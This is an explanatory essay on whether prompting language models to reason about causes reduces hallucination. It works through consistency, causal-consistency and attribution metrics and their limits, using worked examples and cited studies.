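# Does prompting a language model to reason causally reduce hallucination? Consistency scores, attributable rates and their limits

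## Hallucination, causal reasoning and the question being tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing to predict each next word from the words before it, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The text that a user gives the model is the prompt. It may contain only a question, or it may also include instructions on how to answer and documents to draw on. Changing the prompt can change the answer without changing the model, so a better prompt is one of the easiest remedies to try when a model gets things wrong.

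Language models make errors, often in fluent and confident prose that makes the errors hard to spot. These errors are usually called hallucinations. Some researchers have proposed that a model hallucinates less when it is prompted to reason about causes and effects. Their evidence is mostly scores that measure how consistent the answers are or how much of an answer a source supports. Whether a better score means fewer errors depends partly on what counts as an error.

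### Factuality and faithfulness

"Hallucination" covers two kinds of failure, which usually occur together. A statement fails on factuality if it is false, and on faithfulness if the documents in the prompt do not support it.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful to its source. A user gives the model a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where the games took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", although the answer faithful to the document would be "Mars", which is false.

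Bang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for output that conflicts with the prompt or with the model's training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 says, after the Paris games, that the latest Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo. By their definition, the answer is wrong but is not a hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts both kinds of failure as hallucinations and calls them factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. The wider usage suits the causal proposal better, since its supporters promise fewer errors of both kinds, but it only works if writers specify each time which kind they mean.

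This matters in practice. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria out formally. They treat an answer as a set of claims, a claim being the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer contains a hallucination if the reference text fails to support even one claim. Under the factual criterion, it does so only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination by the faithfulness criterion and perfectly fine by the factual one. (Their factual criterion takes the reference to be true. Against the Mars document, it would mark "Paris" as an error.)

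They then measured how much the choice of criterion changes the result. A human annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and several language models judged the same answers. Of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, the annotator judged 147 correct. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinations when its prompt resembled the faithfulness criterion, and 40 when its prompt described factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second. The judge's instructions can therefore change the measured hallucination rate greatly even when the answers stay the same. A causal prompt could also shift a faithfulness score merely by leading a model to add or drop true details, without changing how many false claims it makes.

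### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts, one about pretraining and one about how people grade models.

The part about pretraining starts from a sorting task. Mix valid statements half and half with random errors, and sort the mixture by the probability that the model assigns to each statement. Sorting ought to be easier than writing, because a model that writes only valid statements has in effect already sorted the valid from the invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise:

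error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. Spelling follows patterns, so the sorting goes well and the bound allows the error rate to be low. Because birthdays follow no pattern, if a fifth of those in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

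Later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although over three-quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

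Some errors have causes other than a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1.

I think the contrast between the birthday and the letter count is the most useful part of this work for judging any prompt that asks for reasoning.

 

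The prompt already contained everything needed to count the letters, and working through it step by step was enough. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training data; at best, it might lead the model to decline to answer. A causal prompt should therefore help most when the source or the model already contains the relevant facts but the model connects them badly.

Some researchers blame hallucination on this kind of bad connection. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting the next word teaches a model which things occur together, but not which cause the others. *CIP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient has a fever, a cough and chest pain, and a model relying on correlation answers "COVID-19" because the words often appear together. Tracing the causes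 would link the fever and cough to a viral infection and leave open a separate cause for the chest pain.

Ma and colleagues credit this diagnosis partly to Kalai and colleagues, which overstates what their paper claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions spurious correlations only in a list of factors that other researchers cite. It attributes hallucination mainly to unlearnable facts, ill-suited models and grading that rewards guesses. The correlation account is plausible for false claims about why something happened, but it does little to explain errors about facts such as people's birthdays.

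### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a set of events or variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. Turning the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together determine the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. The graph's arrows show what depends on what, but not by how much, so *Causal Models* adds equations. Gas level and flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame, where 1 is rare and 3 is well done.

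The grill's graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to where it started. The knob affects the meat, and nothing about the meat affects the knob. By contrast, a graph of a bank account with one arrow for each effect contains a cycle, because a larger balance earns more interest and the interest increases the balance.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Suppose the knob is on high and the flame is at 3, and someone forces the flame down to 1 without using the knob or the igniter. In the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into the flame and keeps all the others. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. Someone who only observes a flame of 1 on a normally working grill with the igniter pressed can infer from the correlation that the gas level is also 1, but that inference would be wrong after the intervention.

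A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, last night the flame was high and the meat came out well done. If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare. To work this out, one keeps the facts of that evening (gas connected, knob on high, igniter pressed, meat on the grill), sets the flame to low (1) and recalculates only what the flame affects. One does not reason backwards from the low flame to conclude that the knob was on low.

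### The hypothesis as a chain

A direct prompt asks a question without asking for reasoning. A step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, without mentioning causes. A causal prompt asks for reasoning about causes and effects, or supplies a causal graph to reason from. The hypothesis is that a causal prompt changes the model's reasoning, that this makes its answers more consistent, and that more consistent answers contain fewer falsehoods. Ma and colleagues argue this for prompts, and Li, Shen and colleagues make a similar argument for training in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (2025).

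Researchers have a score for most parts of this chain:

| Part of the chain | Score | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Causal prompt → changed reasoning | none of its own; double counterfactual consistency (DCC) comes closest | whether a model returns to its first answer after someone changes the question and then undoes the change |
| Changed reasoning → more consistent answers | logical consistency | absence of contradiction among answers to logically related questions |
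| | sampling agreement | how often a model repeats its answer to a repeated question |
| | causal consistency score (CCS) | share of answers whose causal claims form an acyclic graph |
| More consistent answers → fewer falsehoods | attributable rate (AR) | share of an answer's claims that a given source supports |
| | attributable count (AC) | number of supported claims per answer |
| | causal hallucination rate (CHR) | accuracy on causally linked pairs of events minus accuracy on unlinked pairs |
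| The whole chain | prevented fraction | share of the errors made under one prompt that disappears, on balance, under another |

Each score describes a set of answers, so none of them alone measures a link between causal reasoning and hallucination. Testing for one requires comparing the same model on the same questions under different prompts. Even then, a rise in both CCS and AR would not show that consistency reduced the errors, because the prompt might have raised each score separately. For instance, a prompt that supplies a causal graph also gives the model a summary of the source, which could raise AR directly. AR also measures faithfulness to the source, which tracks factuality only as far as the source is true and complete, and the document about the Olympics on Mars was neither.

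### The reservoir example

A source of four sentences is enough to try the scores by hand:

> Heavy rain filled the reservoir. The full reservoir forced operators to open the spillway. The open spillway flooded the valley road. The bridge was closed for repainting.

Suppose that a user gives a model this source and asks what happened. Answer A makes a single claim:

1. Opening the spillway flooded the valley road.

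Answer B makes five:

1. Heavy rain filled the reservoir.
2. The full reservoir forced operators to open the spillway.
3. The open spillway flooded the valley road.
4. The flood closed the bridge.
5. The closure of the bridge cut off the school.

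## Logical consistency: agreement and contradiction among answers

Answer B attributes the bridge's closure to the flood, although the source gives repainting as the reason, and it adds a claim about a school that the source never mentions. A test for contradictions would not flag this answer, because no two of its five claims contradict each other.

Logical consistency is the degree to which a model's answers agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Some writers use the term more broadly. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) separates logical consistency from factual consistency, meaning agreement with single facts in a knowledge base, but it also counts a contradiction with the knowledge base as a logical inconsistency. The narrower sense suits the causal proposal better, because if consistency included agreement with the facts, the claim that consistent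 answers contain fewer falsehoods would be partly true by definition.

### Five kinds of consistency

Seven questions about the reservoir are enough to tell the main kinds apart:

1. Did the flood close the bridge?
2. Did the bridge close because of the flood?
3. Is it false that the flood closed the bridge?
4. Did the bridge close?
5. Which came first, the filling of the reservoir or the opening of the spillway?
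6. Which came first, the opening of the spillway or the flooding of the road?
7. Which came first, the filling of the reservoir or the flooding of the road?

Let f(q) be 1 if the model answers yes to question q and 0 if it answers no.

| Kind | Questions | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 1, asked n times | m/n, where m is the count of the most common answer |
| Stability under paraphrase | 1 and 2 | share of pairs with f(q′) = f(q) |
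| Negation consistency | 1 and 3 | share of pairs with f(not q) = 1 − f(q) |
| Consistency under entailment | 1 and 4 | share of pairs with f(p) ≤ f(q), where p entails q |
| Transitivity | 5, 6 and 7 | share of sets of items whose answers form no loop |

Models usually generate words partly at random, so a repeated question can get different answers. If a model answers question 1 with eight yeses and two noes, its sampling agreement is 0.8. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculate agreement this way in *Aligning with Logic*, using ten samples. Counting matching pairs of samples instead would give 29 out of 45, or 0.64, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. The similar term "self-consistency" often refers to a method that samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang,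 Wei and colleagues (2022) report that this method raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by 17.9 points.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a probabilistic version of negation consistency, in which the probability of a true fact should be one minus the probability of its negation.

The entailment holds in only one direction. A model that answers yes to question 1 must also answer yes to question 4 to be consistent, but if it answers no to question 1, either answer to question 4 is consistent, since the bridge may have closed for some other reason. The formula therefore fails only when the model answers yes to question 1 and no to question 4.

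Answers about the order of events should be transitive. If the reservoir filled before the spillway opened, and the spillway opened before the road flooded, then the reservoir filled before the road flooded. If we draw an arrow from each earlier event to the later one, the opposite answer to question 7 would create a loop, which means the answers would contradict each other.

Suppose a model always names the flood as the cause. It answers yes to questions 1, 2 and 4, answers no to question 3 and puts the events in the right order. It gets a perfect score on all five measures, even though three of its seven answers are false. A model that answers yes to every yes-or-no question does almost as well, because it fails only the negation test.

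### What a contradiction proves

If a model answers yes to both question 1 and question 3, or no to both, exactly one of the two answers is false. Evaluators can therefore count one false answer without knowing which of the two it is.

Take N pairs of questions, each about a statement and its strict negation, which gives 2N answers. A contradictory pair contains one false answer, and a consistent pair contains either none or two. If C pairs are contradictory and W pairs are consistently wrong, then:

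false answers = C + 2W

error rate = (C + 2W) / 2N = (1 − s)/2 + W/N

Here s is negation consistency, which equals 1 − C/N. Since W cannot be negative, the error rate is at least (1 − s)/2. A model with 80% consistency therefore gets at least 10% of its answers wrong.

Consistency does not put a useful upper limit on the error rate. Each contradictory pair contains one correct answer, so if s is the share of pairs that are consistent, the error rate can be at most (1 + s)/2, which rises as consistency improves. The error rate is exactly 50% for a model that contradicts itself on every pair, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 100% for a perfectly consistent model.

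The following example has 1,000 pairs, and so 2,000 answers, before and after a change of prompt:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 120 | 20 |
| Consistently wrong pairs | 100 | 200 |
| Consistently right pairs | 780 | 780 |
| Negation consistency | 88% | 98% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 6% | 1% |
| False answers | 120 + 200 = 320 | 20 + 400 = 420 |
| Actual error rate | 16% | 21% |

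The simplest explanation for these numbers is that 100 contradictory pairs became consistently wrong and the other pairs did not change. Each of the 100 pairs then went from one false answer to two. If the new prompt had instead made x of them consistently correct and the rest consistently wrong, the number of false answers would have changed by 100 − 2x. Removing contradictions therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the contradictory pairs become correct.

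That seems likely when the model has the fact but has misread one of the questions. It seems much less likely when the model lacks the fact, such as an obscure birthday. In that case, a prompt might only lead the model to give the same wrong date every time.

The other kinds of consistency also give a minimum share of false answers. If two paraphrases of a question get different answers, exactly one answer is false, as in a contradictory pair. If a question has a single right answer and the most common answer appears m times in n samples, at least 1 − m/n of the sampled answers are false. When two answers violate an entailment, at least one is false. When three answers order three events in a loop, one or two are false, provided that the events really have an order.

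None of these floors helps with an error that a model repeats consistently. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a small reasoning model asked to name the city where a company has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York, which the dataset labels a hallucination. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model explains a claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer names Canberra both times, but a model could also defend Sydney both times.

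An answer with no false claims can still mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that systems that check whether a claim follows validly from verified premises can miss misleading claims, because people draw conclusions that do not follow logically. For example, "The road flooded and the bridge closed" is true of the reservoir story, but many readers would take it to mean that the flood closed the bridge.

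### Contradictions in fact-checking

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) study contradictions among models' fact-checking verdicts. They ask questions, some about compound statements, drawn from knowledge graphs. These are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A consistent model should answer yes to "p and q" exactly when it answers yes to both p and q, and yes to "p or q" when it answers yes to at least one of them.

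*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* reports that widely used models showed poor consistency on the complex questions, and that Ghosh and colleagues trained models further, with context from the graphs, to improve their consistency.

A model could pass some tests of compound statements without reasoning logically. By De Morgan's laws, "neither p nor q" means the same as "not p, and not q". A model that answered yes to every statement of either form would never violate this equivalence, but it would be right only a quarter of the time if all combinations of truth values were equally common.

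The error floor also depends on strict negations. It would not hold if a test negated facts by swapping the object for another entity. For example, an actor may have starred in both film A and film B, so answering yes to both statements need not be a contradiction.

Wording causes problems even with strict negations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. A "yes" to that question is also ambiguous in ordinary English. The paper gives "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" as a more neutral pair, which is why question 3 above is worded as it is.

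Contradictions can also be tested with open questions, which don't have yes-or-no answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted a negation into questions from six benchmarks, turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to both contradicts itself. When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

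In these cases the second answer is the false one, because the first was correct. The models could produce the fact but mishandled the word "not". The open models, whose confidence Yoon and colleagues could measure, repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This suggests that many contradictions come from misreading the question, and a prompt that leads a model to restate the question might remove some of them.

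### Scores that include correctness

Some measures with "consistency" in their names also require the right answer. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. One base question gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and the fact that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Others add a double negation, reverse the expected answer or use the passive voice.

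GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the families. It handled 98.7% of the passive rewordings but 72.4% of the contrapositives, so its stability under ordinary paraphrase did not extend to rewordings that change the logical form.

Gu and Chen call the 60.3% figure family consistency. A family with five wrong answers that fit together would count as inconsistent, and the score can never exceed accuracy on the base questions. This makes it a safer guide to errors than pure consistency. Scored the same way, the 1,000 pairs in the worked example would score 78% both before and after the new prompt, so the change would not look like an improvement. However, the score cannot test whether consistency leads to correctness, because correctness is part of the score.

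The same goes for deductive consistency. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DeduCE*, give a model a problem along with the first k steps of a correct solution, then check a value that the model should reach l steps later:

deductive consistency(k, l) = (problems where the model reaches the correct value) / (all problems)

Pandey and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, changed the numbers so that memorised answers would be useless, and compared six models on the 165 problems that passed their checks. All the models scored close to 100% on the original problems. With new numbers, scores fell by 15–30% as the distance grew from one step to five, while supplying more of the solution at the start made little difference. The test compares each model's output with a reference solution, not with its other answers, so a model that took a valid route missing from the reference could lose marks,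 although the researchers found that the models' steps mostly matched the reference.

This study is useful for judging causal prompts because a causal explanation also consists of linked steps. The decline over several steps suggests that long chains will contain more errors than short ones, even when the model has all the premises.

### Entailment and transitivity

Some rules are easy to satisfy by accident. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, work out how easy by counting combinations of truth values. Take the rule that if a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a Golden Retriever is a mammal. Seven of the eight possible combinations satisfy it. The simpler rule that a Golden Retriever is a mammal if it is a dog holds in three of four, and a negation rule holds in one of two. They correct for this with:

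ρ = (satisfaction − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correction for chance, a model that satisfies each rule with probability 0.9 would score 0.8 for negation but only 0.2 for transitivity, so uncorrected percentages for different kinds of consistency are not comparable.

Richardson and colleagues applied the method to twelve models that had only been pretrained, and measured the percentage of examples on which each model beat chance. On negation, no model scored above about 23%. On the transitivity rule, larger models in Google's Gemma-3 family did worse, with scores falling from 81% for the smallest to 40% for the largest.

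This does not mean that the larger model makes more false statements. The score is based on next-word probabilities, and larger models give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a". Both continuations are true, but "dog" is more natural. The method adjusts the probabilities to allow for competing words, but some of the measured inconsistency may still reflect a preference for one true statement over another.

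Liu and colleagues measure transitivity from a model's judgements about pairs of items. The model compares summaries by coherence, documents by relevance, or events by order, two at a time. The researchers draw an arrow for each verdict and check sets of five items for loops. Random choices would avoid a loop about 12% of the time, because 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns have none. The causal consistency score applies the same check for loops to causal claims.

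Liu and colleagues compared direct and step-by-step prompts on ten models. Transitivity fell with the step-by-step prompt in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and was unchanged in the other. On the summaries, Llama-2-13B's transitivity dropped from 86.6% to 55.8%, even though its agreement with human judges rose from 58.3% to 66.6%. They suggest that a model may apply a slightly different standard each time it reasons. That is plausible for coherence, where reasonable people differ, and a loop among such preferences need not contain a false statement. But the order of events is more objective, and on that task transitivity and agreement with people both fell for all ten models.

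A model that always picks the first summary shown can also score high on transitivity, because its choices never form a loop if the summaries always appear in the same order. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the two summaries and check whether the verdict stays the same, a property they call commutativity. Mistral-7B scored 95.1% for transitivity on the summaries but only 59.9% for commutativity. When the researchers reworded the comparison prompt, the wordings that produced higher commutativity usually also produced verdicts that agreed better with human judges, so some kinds of consistency tend to go with correctness.

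Training also raised a model's consistency without improving its judgments. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B on comparisons of summaries, and in one version they added comparisons with the relation negated. Negation consistency, which measures how often the model reverses its answer when the question is reversed, rose from 60.8% to 87.9%, while agreement with human judges went from 70.1% to 69.7%.

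### Declined answers and questions with several right answers

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has perfect sampling agreement and perfect stability under paraphrase, and it states no falsehoods. Its negation consistency is 100% if pairs of answers without a contradiction count as consistent, 0% if the answers must be opposite, and undefined if declined questions are excluded. A prompt that makes a model decline more often can therefore raise consistency and reduce false statements without producing any more correct answers. Anyone comparing prompts should report how many questions the model answered.

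"Cannot be determined" is different because it is a claim about what the premises allow. When Gu and Chen ran GPT-5.4 with a higher reasoning setting, it gave this answer to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", up from 5 before, and was wrong every time. If it had given this answer to all 250, its answers would have been completely consistent and all false. The extra reasoning helped on other types of question, such as nested negations, and overall family consistency stayed at 86.6%. A step-by-step prompt also left GPT-5.4's family consistency unchanged and raised GPT-5.4-mini's only from 60.3% to 61.7%, which was not statistically significant.

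Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has many right answers, and a model that says Paris, Rome and Lisbon in three attempts has a sampling agreement of one third even though it made no errors. The floor of 1 − m/n does not apply here because it assumes a single right answer. Turning each answer into a full statement before comparing them solves the problem, since "Paris is not the capital of Spain" and "Rome is not the capital of Spain" do not conflict.

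Questions about causes often have several correct answers. Asked why the valley road flooded, a model could correctly name the rain, the full reservoir or the open spillway. Suppose it names a different one each time under a direct prompt but always names the spillway under a causal prompt. Sampling agreement would rise to 100%, while the number of false answers would stay at zero.

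## Causal consistency: acyclic graphs, reversed interventions and false causal links

Sampling agreement is not specific to causal reasoning, so researchers have designed other scores for it, including the causal consistency score (CCS), double counterfactual consistency (DCC), the causal hallucination rate (CHR) and causal epistemic consistency. Of these four, only CHR compares the model's answers with correct ones.

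### Loops in the graph

Ma and colleagues calculate CCS with a short algorithm. It splits the answer into claims, finds every pair of events that the answer presents as cause and effect, and draws an arrow for each pair. It then checks whether any path along the arrows returns to an event it has already passed through.

CCS of one answer = 1 if the graph has no loop, 0 if it has at least one

The CCS of a set of answers is the average, which is the share of answers without a loop.

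"CCS" also stands for contrast-consistent search, a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that looks for signs of truth in a model's internal activity. It can also mean the causal contribution score, which Kurra, Ruksana and Vishal (2026) use in *Unmasking Hallucinations* to measure how much an output word depends on the words of the prompt. In causal inference, "consistency" has an unrelated meaning, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* gives as the assumption that a person's observed outcome equals their potential outcome under the treatment they received.

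Answer A about the reservoir has one arrow and Answer B has five. Neither contains a loop, so both score 1, even though B makes two unsupported claims.

Answer B could not have scored 0 even if every direction were wrong, with the flooded road opening the spillway and the full reservoir making it rain. Its five arrows form a chain, which is acyclic in all 32 ways of pointing them. An answer can fail only if it connects the same events by more than one route, which short answers rarely do. An answer with no causal claims, such as "The valley road flooded" or "I don't know", produces an empty graph, for which the algorithm returns 1. It is therefore surprising that the averages Ma and colleagues report for direct prompts go as low as 0.05.

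Many wrong graphs contain no loops. Six events in time order form 15 pairs in which the earlier event might have caused the later one, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible graphs whose arrows all point forwards in time. All of them score 1, but at most one has exactly the right arrows.

CCS can also give a correct answer a score of 0. For example, an answer that correctly describes how a bank balance and its interest increase each other scores 0 because it contains a loop. The loop disappears if the answer says that January's balance earned interest that increased February's balance, provided the program treats the two balances as separate. The same problem arises in one of Ma and colleagues' training examples, which concerns Chinese economic statistics. GPT-4o described its causes as a "nested structure with feedback", in which a bias towards industrial data eventually reinforces overreliance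 on those data. Ma and colleagues list a "causal consistency" of 0.91 for this example, but a single answer can only have a CCS of 0 or 1, so the figure must come from a different measure with almost the same name.

The result also depends on how the program matches events. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026), which compares ways of building causal graphs with language models, notes that matching events complicates the task. If an answer states that the flood closed the bridge, and later that the shutting of the crossing brought on the high water, a program that treats these as four separate events will miss the loop. Some contradictions never produce a loop. An answer containing both "The flood closed the bridge" and "The flood did not close the bridge" can still score 1, because the second sentence adds no arrow to the graph.

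*Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* leaves out the cycle results for one of its methods because that method avoids cycles by design. Scores from causal prompts that supply an acyclic graph call for similar caution, because a model that copies the given arrows will score 1 whether or not they are right.

### Checking the arrows themselves

An alternative is to compare an answer's arrows with those in a reference graph. The graph for the reservoir source has four arrows: rain to full reservoir, full reservoir to open spillway, open spillway to flooded road, and repainting to closed bridge.

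| Answer | CCS | Share of its arrows that are in the reference | Share of reference arrows it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| B with every arrow reversed | 1 | 0/5 | 0/4 |
| "The valley road flooded" | 1 | undefined | 0/4 |

The comparison separates four answers that CCS treats as equal. It would also accept a true feedback loop, because the loop would be in the reference. Li and colleagues use a version of this method. Their grading instructions allow up to ten points each for the events, arrows and overall structure of a model's graph, judged against a correct graph. However, someone has to produce the correct graph, and many questions about causes don't have a single one.

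Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, deal with questions of that sort, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They had GPT-5.4 turn each answer into a graph and then judge every causal arrow separately:

score = (arrows that the answer clearly states) / (all causal arrows), or 0 if there are no causal arrows

An answer without causal claims therefore gets the lowest possible score on this measure but the highest possible CCS. On 220 questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 65.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 63.4%, and GLM-5.1, the lowest of the six models, averaged 54.1%. An arrow counts if the answer states it explicitly and in a clear direction, even if the causal claim is false, so Answer B would get five out of five. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the score as a full judgement of causal correctness, and they grade the content of each answer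 separately. Some lost points may also reflect GPT-5.4's mistakes in drawing the graph, since every arrow it rejected was one it had extracted from the same answer.

*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure, a "causal consistency index", which scores a claim by the confidence in the claims that lead to it in an already validated graph. Under its formula, a claim with nothing leading to it scores 0. The rain that filled the reservoir would therefore count against an answer, even though it is the correct start of the causal chain.

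### Undoing a change

A model that understands what causes what should be able to work out the effects of an intervention, and then the effects of reversing it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, turn this idea into a test with three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It makes a change to the question and answers the changed version.
3. It makes another change that restores the original question, and answers once more.

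If T = 0 stands for the original question, T = 1 for the changed one and Z for everything that stays the same, then:

DCC = 1 if first answer(T = 0, Z) = third answer(T = 0, Z), and 0 otherwise

A model's DCC on a dataset is the share of questions on which the two answers match. A prompt with a few worked examples leads the model through all three steps in one response. Computing DCC doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the changed question. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses metrics that balance accuracy on factual and counterfactual questions, which requires knowing the correct answers to both.

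In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a shop sells 40 televisions, a quarter of them smart TVs, an eighth analogue and the rest OLED. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, correctly answered that the shop sold 25 OLED sets. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs without changing the total, and calculated 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again, so DCC was 1.

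Phi-4 failed on a problem about finding the number of bouncy balls in a collection of 62 toys. It first gave the correct answer, 14, then raised the total to 70 and got 22. In the third step, it restored the total to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, which made the answer 16. All three calculations were right for the questions as Phi-4 had written them, but it had reversed the change incorrectly.

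A model can pass the test while being wrong about the causes. Suppose a model wrongly attributes the bridge's closure to the flood. It answers yes when asked whether the flood closed the bridge, no under the assumption that the road never flooded, and yes again when the flood is restored. DCC is 1, although the first and third answers are false. The test does not check whether the second answer is correct either. Phi-4 would still have passed the television problem if it had answered 12 instead of 20, and so would a model that gave the same answer all three times.

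Lin and colleagues see this independence from accuracy as an advantage because it separates a model's ability to reason about changes from its ability to answer the original question. That is reasonable for studying reasoning, but the independence also means that a pass is weak evidence that the answer is true. Some failures are uninformative too, because the program compares answers as text and may treat equal numbers in different formats as different.

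### What DCC showed on real models

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, two each from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families. They used GSM8K, MATH, which has harder problems from mathematics competitions, and CruxEval, in which a model works out the input or output of a short program. For comparison, they measured accuracy by asking each question twice and accepting an answer only if the two responses agreed.

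On GSM8K, most models scored higher on accuracy than on DCC. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised many of the problems and could answer them without reasoning. Pandey and colleagues found that scores fell when they changed the numbers in GSM8K problems, which fits this explanation. But the toy problem suggests another explanation. A model that understands the original problem can still fail at the extra task of inventing a change and then reversing it exactly.

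On MATH, both DCC and accuracy were low. On CruxEval, DCC was generally higher than accuracy, which matters more for anyone hoping to use consistency as a sign of truth. If a model gives matching answers on a share d of questions and correct first answers on a share a, it must give matching wrong answers on at least d − a of them. With a DCC of 70% and an accuracy of 50%, for example, the model would repeat the same error on at least 20% of the questions. The inequality applies only roughly to Lin and colleagues' results, because they measured accuracy in separate runs.

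Lin and colleagues also used DCC to choose answers. If the first and third answers differed, they discarded the response and sampled another, and they stopped when the two matched. This took 3.97 attempts on average. They tried it mainly on altered versions of the benchmarks:

| Questions | Effect of resampling until the answers match |
|---|---|
| GSM8K with an added condition | substantial gains over a direct question and over a prompt with worked examples |
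| GSM8K with irrelevant information added | substantial gains, except for Qwen models, which did better with a direct question |
| CruxEval with a text string in the program changed | gains for Llama models, losses for the others |
| Original GSM8K | little or no gain over worked examples alone |
| Original CruxEval | gains for Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini |

The exception for Qwen seems to come from the worked examples, which reduced its accuracy even without the DCC steps. In one problem about packing sunscreen, Qwen3 8B followed the format of the examples and got the reversal wrong by doubling the size of the bottle. Without examples, it checked its work as it usually does and corrected a similar error. When Lin and colleagues gave the Qwen models only instructions, resampling did better than asking the question directly on both altered versions of GSM8K.

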